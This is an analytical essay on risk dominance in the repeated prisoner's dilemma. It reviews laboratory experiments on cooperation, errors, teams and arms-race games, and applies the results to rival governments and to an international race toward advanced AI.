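Leniency makes sense because harsh punishment after an accidental defection loses both players many points. Suppose that Ann and Bob are both cooperating and an error turns Ann's move into a defection. Cooperation ends for good if both follow Grim, whereas if both follow tit-for-tat, they take turns defecting until another error interrupts the sequence. In the most favourable game, two Grim players or two tit-for-tat players expect 48 points each when there are no errors. With a one in eight chance of error, the Grim players expect 19.6 points each and the tit-for-tat players 30.6.

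Fudenberg and his co-authors compared tit-for-tat with Always Defect to test whether risk dominance still predicted cooperation, and found little evidence that it did. In their games, a player who cooperates pays a cost to give the partner a larger benefit, and δ is 0.875. With a one in eight chance of error, tit-for-tat is risk-dominant only if the benefit is at least 2.5 times the cost, but cooperation rose most between ratios of 1.5 and 2.

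Bigoni and colleagues reply that tit-for-tat is the wrong strategy to use, because it is not an equilibrium in any of these games. They propose one that they call Payback. A player who follows it starts by cooperating and, if the partner alone defects, defects until the partner cooperates. A player who alone defects, even by accident, cooperates in the next round and accepts the punishment. After Ann's accident, Bob would defect once while Ann cooperated, which would compensate him, and both would then go back to cooperating. Two Payback players expect 38.8 points each in the game where two Grim players expect 19.6. Payback is also an equilibrium in all six treatments:

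| Benefit ÷ cost | Chance of error | Required confidence, tit-for-tat | Required confidence, Payback | First-round cooperation | Cooperation, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | none is enough | 81% | 54% | 32% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 52% | 40% | 75% | 49% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 35% | 27% | 79% | 61% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 17% | 13% | 76% | 59% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 10% | 8% | 87% | 82% |
| 4 | none | 5% | 5% | 83% | 78% |

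With Payback, cooperation becomes risk-dominant between ratios of 1.5 and 2, where the largest rise in cooperation occurred. The reply removes the contradiction, but two things weaken it. First, Bigoni and her co-authors chose the strategy after the results were known. Second, the original puzzle depends on treating 50% as a sharp threshold. With tit-for-tat, the required confidence is only 2 percentage points above 50% at a ratio of 2, and it also falls most between 1.5 and 2, so the data would not have puzzled an analyst who expected cooperation to change gradually with risk.

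It is also unclear whether many people play Payback. When Bigoni and colleagues added it to the 11 strategies in the original study, they estimated that 7% to 17% of participants followed it, depending on the treatment. The estimated share following tit-for-tat fell to zero in four of the six treatments. But with a shorter list, replacing tit-for-tat with Payback hardly changed how well the strategies fitted the data, so it is hard to tell from participants' choices which of the two they followed. Like Grim in games without errors, Payback may be more useful for measuring the risk than for describing behaviour.

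Two features of the table remain unexplained whichever strategy is used. At a ratio of 1.5, 54% of participants cooperated in the first round, although cooperation was not risk-dominant. In comparable games without errors, the highest rate was 32% in the seventh supergame. Also, as the ratio rises from 2 to 4, the confidence required for Payback falls from 40% to 13%, but first-round cooperation stays between 75% and 79%. When observation is poor, the condition still correctly predicts the direction in which cooperation changes, but it predicts the level less reliably.

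Errors may also limit how much communication helps. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) studied messages in games with noisy observation. In *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andres (2023) describes their question as how much communication people need to sustain cooperation, and cites them among the evidence that communication reduces strategic uncertainty. Players would probably need to keep talking during play, because a promise made beforehand can reassure a partner about the other side's intentions but can't show whether an apparent defection five rounds later was an accident.

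### Different tastes for cooperation

The usual calculation assumes that both players want only to earn as much as possible. In Kartal and Müller's (2022) theory, as *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* summarises it, people instead differ in their preferences over strategies for the repeated game. One person may like to cooperate with a cooperator even when betrayal would pay slightly better, while another does not. Whether cooperation emerges then depends on the mix of people, and each player is unsure what sort of person the partner is.

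Most of the experiments above cannot distinguish between the two accounts. Andres argues that communication increases cooperation by changing beliefs, but he notes that Kartal and Müller explain the same increase with their model. Larger groups should also cooperate less under either account. If half of all people are inclined to cooperate, only about one in 16 randomly chosen groups of four will be made up entirely of such people.

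There is good evidence that people differ. Some of the Pittsburgh participants cooperated whatever the others did, and in the pooled experiments a participant's first choice predicted later ones even after researchers allowed for experience. Duffy and colleagues found that some participants never cooperated with the computer program and others always did, although it had no feelings to consider, so the differences need not come from a taste for cooperating with other people. They attribute the differences to how closely people attend to the problem. Participants who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning earned more and made fewer mistakes. Among those with lower scores, the more patient were more likely to start by cooperating, as if relying on a habit from outside the laboratory.

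The two accounts are compatible: people differ, so it is reasonable to have doubts about a stranger. But tastes complicate the calculation, because someone who dislikes betraying a cooperator will cooperate with less confidence that the other player will too.

### When the game changes

Experimenters usually keep the payoffs, the group size and δ fixed for a whole session, which gives participants time to learn what works. After ten supergames with X = $9, Boczoń and colleagues instead changed the group size without warning, from two players to four in some sessions and from four to two in others.

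Cooperation rose at once when conditions improved. In the last supergame in groups of four, 18% of participants cooperated in the first round. In the next supergame, in pairs, 60% did, and the rate was still 58% at the end. When conditions got worse, cooperation fell slowly. First-round cooperation was 53% in the last supergame in pairs and 60% in the first in groups of four, even though the required confidence had jumped from 33% to 69%. First-round cooperation then fell to 17% by the twentieth supergame. After enough practice, the condition predicted behaviour about as well as in sessions where nothing had changed.

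These participants always met new partners after the change, and they had ten supergames to adjust. Boczoń and her co-authors considered changing the group size in the middle of a supergame, which would be closer to a shift in an existing relationship. They decided against it, partly because a surprise works only once, so they would have had only one supergame to observe. Warning participants that a change might come would have avoided this problem, but participants would then have acted on their expectations of the change as well as the current payoffs. The condition has therefore passed its tests mainly in tacit play with clear observation and payoffs fixed throughout each supergame. None of these experiments shows how well it predicts behaviour when two players who already know each other see the payoffs begin to shift.

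## How far the result carries over to governments

The experiments give good reason to expect that governments, like students, will be less willing to hold back the more they would lose by holding back alone. They give much less reason to expect that governments will cooperate as often as students do, or that their behavior will change at the same point, where holding back becomes the better choice against a rival who is equally likely to hold back or not. Theorists of war had already identified the same loss as a cause of conflict, so the case for applying the result to governments does not depend only on the experiments.

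### Fear as a cause of war

In 1960 Thomas Schelling described the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". In his example, an armed homeowner confronts an armed burglar. Neither may want to shoot, but each may do so for fear that the other is about to, and each becomes more dangerous on realising that the other has the same fear. Robert Jervis applied similar reasoning to states in 1978, arguing that they cooperate more readily when they would lose less by being exploited, because a state that can survive a mistake can wait to see whether its rival is hostile. These arguments make it plausible that the exploitation loss matters, but they do not prove it or establish the size of its effect.

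Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) formalized the idea as a theorem in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*. In their model, two groups decide in each period whether to stay peaceful or launch a surprise attack. If both stay peaceful, each receives a payoff π and the game continues. Any attack ends the game. If only one group attacks, it receives F and its victim receives S. If both attack, each receives W, where F > W > S.

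If both sides know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last as long as F is no greater than π/(1−δ), the value of permanent peace. The victim's payoff does not affect this condition, just as it does not affect the equilibrium test for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel then suppose that each side has only its own, slightly inaccurate estimate of what peace is worth in that period. A side with a low enough estimate will attack whatever it expects the other to do. A side with a slightly higher estimate has to allow for the possibility that the other's estimate is that low, so it may attack too, and the same worry affects a side with a still higher estimate. This reasoning stops at the estimate for which peace is worth choosing even if the other side is as likely to attack as not. As the errors shrink towards zero, peace between equals survives only if

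π/(1−δ) > F + (W − S).

The last term is what a side saves by attacking at the same time as its rival instead of being taken by surprise. On the normalised scale of the prisoner's dilemma, π is 1, F is 1 + g, W is 0 and S is −ℓ. The condition then becomes the one for risk dominance, δ/(1−δ) > g + ℓ.

The players in this model need no practice, and they do not start from even odds. A side at the borderline reaches even odds because it cannot tell whether its own estimate is higher or lower than its rival's. This justifies a 50-50 belief better than simply assuming one, but the theorem concerns rational players and is not evidence of how real states behave. It also shows only that peace can survive small doubts, since attacking at once remains an equilibrium however good the payoffs from peace are. Finally, the proof assumes that each side's private estimate is much more informative than what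 the two sides already know in common. Two governments that rely mainly on the same public information might keep the peace even where the condition fails.

The theorem also changes the usual view of deterrence. Suppose both sides acquire a weapon that lowers the attacker's payoff by 1, each side's payoff from a simultaneous war by 2 and the victim's payoff by 5. If neither side had any doubts, the weapon would make peace easier to sustain, because attacking would be less profitable. With doubts, the weapon makes peace harder to sustain, because peace has to be worth 2 more than before (5 − 1 − 2). Weapons that would destroy both sides whoever struck first make peace easier to sustain even with doubts, because striking first no longer protects anyone.

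Chassang and Padro i Miquel use this contrast to explain why nuclear weapons may have kept the peace in the Cold War while semi-automatic weapons have fuelled civil wars in Africa. But they built the model with those two cases in mind, so its fit to them is weak support.

### What changes when the players are governments

Governments differ from laboratory participants in several ways, and these do not all affect the prediction in the same direction:

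| Difference | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One relationship instead of dozens | Payoffs and horizon predict behaviour less well | Many experiments |
| Groups decide | Less restraint at first, but fewer changes of course | Many experiments, with small groups |
| Leaders answer to a domestic audience | Probably less restraint | A few experiments |
| Very high stakes | More restraint if conflict hurts both sides, less if it mainly hurts the victim | Theory and one experiment |
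| Unequal strength | Less restraint if the lead is narrow, possibly more if it is wide | Theory and one experiment |
| Unknown or disputed payoffs | The exploitation loss matters more, but is harder to calculate | Theory |
| Diplomacy and intelligence | Talking favours restraint, but intelligence can work either way | Several experiments on talking, one on secrecy |

### One relationship

In the pooled experiments, risk dominance made less than half as much difference to cooperation in a participant's first supergame as in the fifteenth. Beginners cooperated more than practised players when conditions were bad for cooperation, and less when they were good. Two rival governments have a single relationship, so the first supergame is the better guide to how they would behave.

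Governments start with some experience, since they have dealt with each other before and employ people to study past rivalries. But the participants in the experiments learned by finishing one relationship and starting another under the same rules, which a government cannot do with its main rival. Nearly all the participants were students, and career negotiators may start with different expectations.

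### Groups and their leaders

Governments are groups, and groups tend to be less cooperative than individuals. In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003) reviewed 130 comparisons of the two in games that mix common and conflicting interests. They found that groups were generally more competitive and attributed this to greater fear and greed. The difference was larger when group members decided jointly and when the conflict of interest was severe, and both conditions are likely to hold for rival governments. It was smaller when the experimenter made the opponent reciprocate. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* reports that researchers have also found the effect outside the laboratory and among participants in Japan.

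Most of the psychologists' experiments on repeated play gave participants only one supergame. Cooper and Kagel (2023), in *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, let participants gain experience by playing more than one. The experiment, at Ohio State University, compared 58 two-person teams with 104 individuals. Teammates exchanged messages that their opponents could not see, and then had to agree on a move. The payoffs were T = 175, R = 105, P = 75 and S = 5, with δ = 0.9. The required confidence is 26%, but because g and ℓ are both 2.33, δ is only 0.08 above the risk-dominance threshold.

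| | Individuals | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that both cooperated in the first round, first supergame | 19.2% | 10.3% |
| The same, last supergame that both groups reached | 36.5% | 55.2% |
| Pairs no longer cooperating by round 3, after both cooperated in round 1 | 16.0% | 1.4% |
| Changes of outcome per supergame, after both defected in round 1 | 1.48 | 0.44 |

Teams started out less cooperative than individuals and ended up more cooperative. With only six sessions of each kind, the evidence that teams' cooperation rose faster is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.075). But an earlier experiment by Kagel and McGee, with a fixed number of rounds, produced a similar reversal.

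The teams' messages help to explain the slow start. Many teams defected at first for safety, because they were afraid that their opponents would defect. They often spent several rounds, or even several supergames, discussing cooperation before they tried it. They could not explain themselves to the other team ("This is all so hard without communication," one team complained), so when they did cooperate, they usually hoped to set an example.

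For two governments in a single relationship, the teams' first supergame is more relevant than their last, so the forecast is probably too optimistic because most experiments use individuals. The teams' stability may also carry over to governments. When teammates disagreed about whether to change course, they kept to the existing one 87% of the time, and a government has many more people who can object to a change. Two governments that begin with restraint may therefore keep to it longer than individuals would, but they may also find it harder to end an arms race already under way.

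Domestic politics could make leaders less cooperative. In *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, Pinter, Insko and colleagues found that leaders who were accountable to their group were more competitive than individuals who acted for themselves. Being responsible for someone else's earnings does not seem to be enough to produce this effect. When Cooper and Kagel had one teammate make all the decisions for another who received the same earnings but could not communicate, the decision-makers behaved much like individuals. The effect may therefore depend on whether the group can judge its leader. Pinter and colleagues describe a pressure to benefit one's own group, but this pressure need not favour defection if voters believe that restraint is good for them.

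### Higher stakes

Multiplying every payoff by a million would not change the calculation, because g and ℓ are ratios. High stakes matter when they change some payoffs more than others. In the New York University game with R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the required confidence is 27%. If mutual defection becomes more destructive, so that both P and S fall by 50 points, cooperation becomes safer and the required confidence drops to 7%. If only S falls by 50 points, because a lone cooperator now suffers a disaster, cooperation becomes riskier and the required confidence rises from 27% to 64%.

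*The Costs of Conflict* reports an experiment that supports the first half of this argument. Participants repeatedly chose how heavily to arm and then whether to cooperate or fight. Cooperation was nearly a third higher in sessions where the damage from fighting increased with the stock of arms than in sessions where it did not. This does not show what happens when the damage falls mostly on one side, and no experiment can reproduce a loss that a state might not survive. A government facing such a loss may refuse to weigh it against an average gain, and would then want more confidence than the formula requires.

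### Unequal strength and first strikes

The prisoner's dilemma has no separate move for using weapons. Experimenters have sometimes added one. In *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (Pilisuk, 1984), players could launch a surprise attack or ask to inspect the other's arms. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) used a game in which players had nothing to gain from attacking, so that fear would be the main reason to do it.

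The 228 participants, students at Monash University in Australia, each played one 13-round game with a single partner. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between A$1.70 and A$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for A$1. A player could also pay A$1.50 to strike. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost all earlier lottery earnings and 90% of later ones, and could never strike back. If the two had the same number, the strike ruined both. If the striker had fewer, it ruined only the striker.

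A player who cared only about money, and expected the same of the other, would never strike or buy a rocket. A strike in the last round costs money and gains nothing, so nobody has reason to arm for that round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier one. Participants behaved very differently:

| Version | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 29 | 44.8% | A$7.22 |
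| Equal start, arsenals hidden | 29 | 10.3% | A$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70.0% | A$2.43 |
| The same, with trade | 26 | 26.9% | A$3.27 |

Since each participant played only once, these results suggest that fear can lead to conflict even when players have had no practice. But fear may not have caused every strike. Three players in the first version struck in the last round, when they had more rockets than their partner and so nothing left to fear, which looks more like spite. The experiment also did not vary the loss from being attacked while keeping everything else fixed, so it cannot locate a threshold.

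In the version with trade, the two players could split A$7 each round instead of taking their lottery earnings, if they agreed on the shares. Most agreed on equal shares. A strike ended this trade, so peace was worth more, and strikes became much less common even though one player still started ahead.

The effect of the half-rocket lead seems to contradict Chassang and Padro i Miquel, who argue that unequal strength can make peace easier. They reason that moving first matters little in a very unequal contest because the stronger side will win anyway, so the stronger side has little to fear and the weaker side has little to gain by striking early. The stronger side may still be tempted by what it could win. Peace can last only if the weaker side could do enough damage after a surprise attack to make permanent peace worth more to the stronger side than the prize.

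But half a rocket is a narrow lead, which the weaker player could overturn by buying one rocket. Of the 21 strikes in that version, 15 came when the players were only half a rocket apart. In seven of the nine pairs that stayed at peace, one player was at least one and a half rockets ahead. A narrow lead was also dangerous when the players started equal. One player got ahead in 17 of those pairs, and 13 of these ended in a strike, nine as soon as the lead appeared.

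The theory and the experiment are therefore compatible if narrow leads are dangerous and wide ones are safer. The evidence that wide leads are safer is weaker, because the players created those leads through their own choices, and the pairs that did so may have been more cautious to begin with. The stronger player also had nothing to gain by striking, whereas a much stronger government might gain a great deal.

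### The wrong payoffs or the wrong game

Governments have to guess their rival's payoffs and often disagree internally about their own, so an analyst should calculate the required confidence for a range of plausible payoffs. The theorem suggests that the exploitation loss matters because payoffs are in doubt, so this uncertainty makes risk dominance more relevant to governments, though harder to calculate.

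An analyst can make a worse mistake by choosing the wrong game. In *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) points out that prisoner's dilemma models of arms races leave out the option to use the weapons. In his model, states decide each period whether to build weapons and whether to attack. Two equal states may arm until neither could gain enough from a sudden one-period build-up, and then stop. A prisoner's dilemma model would count this arming as a failure to cooperate, although it may prevent a war.

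Fear can make a state more or less aggressive. According to *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), it makes a state more aggressive when conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a state that expects aggression has more reason to back down, as in Chicken, a game in which a head-on clash is the worst outcome for both players. In the notation of the prisoner's dilemma, S is then higher than P, so the exploitation loss is negative and required confidence no longer has its usual meaning. An analyst should therefore first ask whether being exploited would be worse for a government than mutual conflict. It often would be in an arms race that stops short of war, but perhaps not if the alternative is a nuclear exchange.

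The effect of a longer future is the laboratory result least safe to carry over to governments. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, raising δ favours cooperation because the players face the same payoffs in every round, whatever they did before. McBride and Skaperdas, and separately Tingley, ran experiments in which winning had lasting effects, and found that a longer future led to more conflict. If winning today makes a player stronger tomorrow, more rounds raise the value of winning as well as the value of peace. A government that cares a great deal about the future is therefore not necessarily a safer partner, and payoffs near a decisive threshold are an extreme case of this.

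### Diplomacy and intelligence

Rival governments can usually talk to each other, which favours restraint, but most of the experiments did not let opponents talk. When Kagel (2018), in *Cooperation through communication*, let them talk freely, between 95% and 100% cooperated in the first round, for two-person teams as well as individuals. They did so even though the game had a fixed number of rounds, in which case backward induction implies defecting from the start. They talked mainly about how much more they could earn by cooperating and hardly mentioned punishment. After an early defection, players could usually restore cooperation only by compensating the victim.

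These rates are close to those in the Pittsburgh experiment with messages, so a forecast based on play without messages could be far too pessimistic for governments that negotiate. Groups may not benefit from communication as much as individuals do. Wildschut and colleagues found that the difference between groups and individuals was larger when participants could communicate freely, which would make sense if communication helped individuals more. Kagel's teams of two students showed no such disadvantage, but they are a poor substitute for a government with rival departments. Governments may also have far more to gain than students do from a promise they do not intend to keep.

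A government can use intelligence to estimate how likely its rival is to cooperate, which is more useful than assuming even odds. But information about a rival's weapons can make conflict more likely. In Abbink and colleagues' experiment, hiding the arsenals cut the share of pairs with a strike from 45% to 10%. In 16 of the pairs with hidden arsenals, one player was ahead at some point without knowing it, and none of those pairs had a strike. All three strikes with hidden arsenals ruined both players, and one of the players who struck later said it had been a mistake.

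Secrecy worked by making an attack risky, since a player who attacked and turned out not to be ahead would be ruined. It may not work where a failed attack does the attacker little harm. It also did not reduce spending on rockets, which suggests that the players were still afraid. Intelligence that a rival intends to cooperate should therefore encourage restraint, but intelligence that the rival is temporarily weak may discourage it.

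### The direction of the effect and the cut-off

The best argument for applying the result to governments is that it depends on incentives that are not specific to the laboratory. Any decision-maker who doubts the other side has more reason to refuse restraint when they would lose more if the other side did not return it. Schelling and Jervis reached this conclusion without experiments, and Chassang and Padro i Miquel derived it for players who have no need to learn. In the laboratory, cooperation collapsed when experimenters raised only the exploitation loss. Teams that discussed their choices also gave fear of defection as a main reason for defecting. Governments have more time and expertise than any of these participants, so they should be at least as able to see the risk.

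This evidence does not rule out that, for a particular pair of governments, the risk is too small to matter beside ideology, domestic politics or the personalities of leaders. But these factors would have to be strong enough to outweigh the risk, and the evidence gives no reason to think that they usually favour restraint.

The cut-off does not carry over to governments, because it depends on the group in which participants gained their experience. In Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's example with g and ℓ both equal to 2, the tipping point is a δ of 0.8 only if half of the group begins by cooperating. If only a quarter did, it would be 0.93 by the same calculation. Two governments are not a group of randomly matched strangers, so neither figure applies to them.

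Chassang and Padro i Miquel derive the cut-off without relying on learning, but their theorem gives even odds only to a side that has no idea whether its rival is more or less optimistic about peace than it is. Governments that have watched each other for decades usually have some idea, and that knowledge may justify much more or much less than 50% confidence.

The result is more useful for comparing situations than for predicting what happens in any one of them. If a government would lose less by being betrayed, and nothing else changed, restraint should become more likely. But if the required confidence in the rival's cooperation fell from 55% to 45%, that alone would not show that restraint will hold.

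## How a decisive threshold changes the calculation

A government may come to believe that advanced AI has a decisive threshold, a point at which whoever arrives first gains a lasting advantage that rivals cannot counter. Researchers dispute whether such a threshold exists, but governments act on what they believe, so the calculation below takes the belief as given. In each round, which might last half a year, two governments each choose either to restrain their most advanced AI work or to race.

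Belief in a decisive threshold affects every input to the calculation. The prize for getting ahead raises the temptation gain, g, and the danger of being left behind raises the exploitation loss, ℓ. If the contest may end soon, the continuation probability, δ, is lower. Each government also knows that the other sees the same prize, so it is less confident that the other will hold back.

### Two governments near a threshold

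These payoffs are illustrative, since nobody can measure the real ones. In an ordinary technological rivalry, suppose that T is 14, R is 10, P is 4, S is 0 and δ is 0.95. Mutual restraint earns each government 6 points a round more than a mutual race, or 114 points over the 19 later rounds it can expect. Racing against a restrained rival gains 4 points at once. Compared with racing, restraint therefore leaves a government 110 points better off if the rival also restrains itself and 4 points worse off if the rival races. Restraint has the higher expected payoff if the probability that the rival will restrain itself is above 4/114, or about 4%.

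If a lone sprint might reach a decisive threshold, so that T rises to 40 and S falls to −40, restraint gains 84 points against a restrained rival and loses 44 against a racing one. The required confidence is then about 34%. If each round also brings a 10% chance that the contest ends, δ falls to 0.855 (0.95 × 0.9) and the expected number of later rounds falls from 19 to about six. Restraint then gains only 5 points against a restrained rival, and the required confidence is about 89%.

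Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium in this last case, because δ is above the equilibrium threshold of 0.83. An analyst who checked only for equilibrium would miss the change from 4% to 89%.

The table shows what each input contributes to the required confidence:

| Payoffs | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.855 |
|---|---|---|
| T = 14, S = 0 | 4% | 11% |
| T = 40, S = 0 | 5% | 43% |
| T = 14, S = −40 | 29% | 58% |
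| T = 40, S = −40 | 34% | 89% |

While the horizon is long, the main threat to cooperation is the fear of being left behind, and the prize hardly matters. The prize matters much more when the horizon is short, because little future cooperation remains to outweigh it.

Cooperation is uncertain even in the 34% case, where a δ of 0.95 exceeds the risk-dominance threshold of 0.925 by only 0.025. In laboratory games with margins below 0.2, only 30–60% of players cooperated.

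Whether a government should hold back then depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same. If it puts that chance at 50%, it should hold back when the threshold is 34% and race when it is 89%. If suspicion lowers its estimate to 25%, it should race in both cases. The calculation can also create suspicion, because a government that works out that its rival must be 89% confident before holding back has good reason to expect the rival to race.

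The example assumes that payoffs stop when the contest ends, so an analyst has to include whatever a winner later enjoys, or a loser suffers, in the payoffs of the rounds before the end. It also assumes that the contest is as likely to end under restraint as under racing, which makes sense if a third country could reach the threshold while the two governments hold back. If the 10% chance of ending applies only after rounds in which at least one of them raced, the required confidence falls from 89% to 24%. The required confidence therefore depends heavily on whether restraint by these two governments would keep anyone from reaching the threshold.

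### Fear of the rival and fear of the race

A government may fear that its rival will win the race, or that the race itself will end in disaster, such as a war or an AI system that nobody can control. People who warn about advanced AI often express both fears together, but the two fears have opposite effects on restraint. As the example shows, a government that fears losing must be more confident that its rival will hold back before it holds back itself. A government that fears disaster needs less confidence, because it expects a worse outcome if both sides race.

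Suppose the danger of disaster lowers P from 4 to −20 in the 89% case. Mutual restraint is now worth 30 points a round more than mutual racing, instead of 6. A government that restrains itself alone loses 20 points instead of 44, because the race it stayed out of would also have been bad. The required confidence drops to about 12%.

This assumes that disaster threatens only when both governments race, perhaps because each is hurrying to beat the other. A lone racer could also lose control of its system, and the consequences might not stop at its borders. The table shows what happens if the danger costs 24 points a round wherever it applies, with δ at 0.855:

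| Disaster threatens | T | P | S | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 40 | 4 | −40 | 89% |
| both governments, if both race | 40 | −20 | −40 | 12% |
| also a lone racer | 16 | −20 | −40 | 10% |
| also the side left behind | 16 | −20 | −64 | 20% |

Sprinting is less tempting when the lone racer is in danger. It becomes more tempting if the side left behind is in danger too, because holding back no longer protects a government from the disaster. In the last row, a government that restrains alone loses 44 points, the same as when nobody feared a disaster. The required confidence is below 89% only because mutual restraint has become much more valuable.

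If the danger subtracted 40 points a round instead of 24 and applied to everyone whenever anyone raced, T would fall to 0, below R. Neither government would then want to race if it were sure that the other would not. The game would be a stag hunt even in a single round, but each government would still need to be at least 14% confident that the other would not race.

Fear of disaster also has its full effect only if both governments share it. If one government believes that P is −20 and the other believes that it is 4, the first needs to be 12% confident that its rival will cooperate, and the second needs to be 89% confident. The second will probably race, and if the first understands this, it may not have even 12% confidence. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) similarly expect incentives to favour acceleration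 until countries can coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks.

### When both sides know the date

In the example, the contest has a constant chance of ending. If both governments expected the threshold at a particular date, the game would have a known last round, and by backward induction rational players would defect from the start. Real players behave differently. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and reported a new one at New York University, in which participants played up to 30 supergames of four or eight rounds.

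A game of H rounds has H − 1 rounds after the first, and this number replaces δ/(1−δ) in the formula for required confidence. In the new experiment, R was 51 and P was 39. In the easy version, T was 63 and S was 22, and in the difficult one, T was 87 and S was 5.

| Game | Required confidence | First-round cooperation, supergames 1–15 | First-round cooperation, supergames 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, supergames 16–30 |
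|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Cooperating in the difficult eight-round game requires the same confidence that the other player will cooperate as in the easy four-round game, and Embrey and colleagues found no significant difference in first-round cooperation between the two. Cooperation in longer games therefore depends on how much it is worth compared with the risk of trying it, not merely on how hard people find it to reason back from the last round.

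With practice, most participants learned to cooperate until a late round and then defect, or to defect sooner if their partner defected first. In the easy eight-round game, 57% of participants' play fitted such a plan in the first supergame and 89% in the last. Among pairs that got past the first round without a defection, the most common round for the first defection moved about one round earlier for every ten supergames. The best reply to a partner who plans to defect in round six is to defect in round five, and participants gradually learned this. When Embrey and colleagues simulated many more supergames, first-round cooperation in the easy eight-round game stayed above 80% for a long time, while cooperation in the other three games soon fell below 10%.

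Two governments cannot learn by replaying their rivalry 30 times, but their advisers can work through the same reasoning on paper. In the laboratory, a betrayal in the last round harms the victim no more than one in the first, but near a decisive threshold the last betrayal could determine the outcome of the whole rivalry. With T at 40 and S at −40, a government needs 34% confidence in its rival to hold back until the end when 20 rounds remain, 65% when ten remain and complete certainty when six remain. Governments will seldom know the threshold's date so exactly. If they expect it within a range of years, the pressure to sprint will probably build before the earliest year that either considers plausible.

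### Would a government race alone?

Much of the debate about AI races depends on whether a government would still want to race if it were sure that its rival would not. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that it would not. The paper assumes, for the sake of argument, that artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A rival would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of the system would threaten the state that built it, and the few people in control could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. A government racing alone would face these dangers too, so the payoff from racing alone (T) is lower than the payoff from mutual restraint (R), and the game is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

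Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for a mutual race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The printed table reverses these last two payoffs, but that doesn't fit the game they describe. With the correction, restraint is the better choice for a government that thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to show restraint, even if the two meet only once.

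In another, much less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that China is 20% likely to build it if the United States does not. It considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, so it builds. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would not build. Calling the game a trust dilemma therefore doesn't specify how much trust cooperation requires.

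Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, offer formulas for the boundary between the two kinds of game. Two states choose once between racing and pausing. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that strikes both sides. A safe win is worth 1 and, in the harshest version, a safe loss is worth 0. For two equally capable states with little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give these results:

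| Cost of catastrophe, compared with the value of a safe win | Required confidence |
|---|---|
| below 1.6 | none is enough |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 20% |
| above 8.9 | none is needed |

Below 1.6, each state races whatever it expects the other to do, and above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. These figures depend on the assumed 15%, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of researchers. Still, the wide range between them suggests why people who agree that catastrophe would be terrible can disagree about whether to race. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, has sliders that let readers enter their own probability of catastrophe.

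*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses loses security at once, while the danger from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, lies in the future. Each state therefore does as little safety work as it can. This conclusion depends on leaving disaster out of the states' payoffs. The measure of security has no term for it, so fear of disaster cannot restrain any state.

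Abraham and colleagues include both. In their basic model, exactly one of two countries is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. The other country still benefits when the technology spreads, so coming second is much less frightening than in the example above. Countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation is more stable. Because AGI is certain to arrive, restraint in this model can make it safer but cannot prevent it. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

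*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms and finds that, above a critical market size, they race to achieve AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Firms are not governments, but the result is a reason not to assume that a sufficiently dangerous race will stop by itself.

### Leads and information

Two equal governments are a special case. In Roussel and colleagues' model, one government can lead, with an 88% chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. That leader pauses, even against a racing rival, once catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard keeps racing until the ratio reaches 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up, so between those two values only the leader pauses.

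The laggard's choice depends on how much it would lose by coming second. If a safe loss is worth half as much as a safe win, instead of nothing, the laggard's figure falls from 3.6 to 1.3. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, similarly finds that a weak laggard, or one in a moderately hostile rivalry, deploys a risky technology only after drawing level with the leader.

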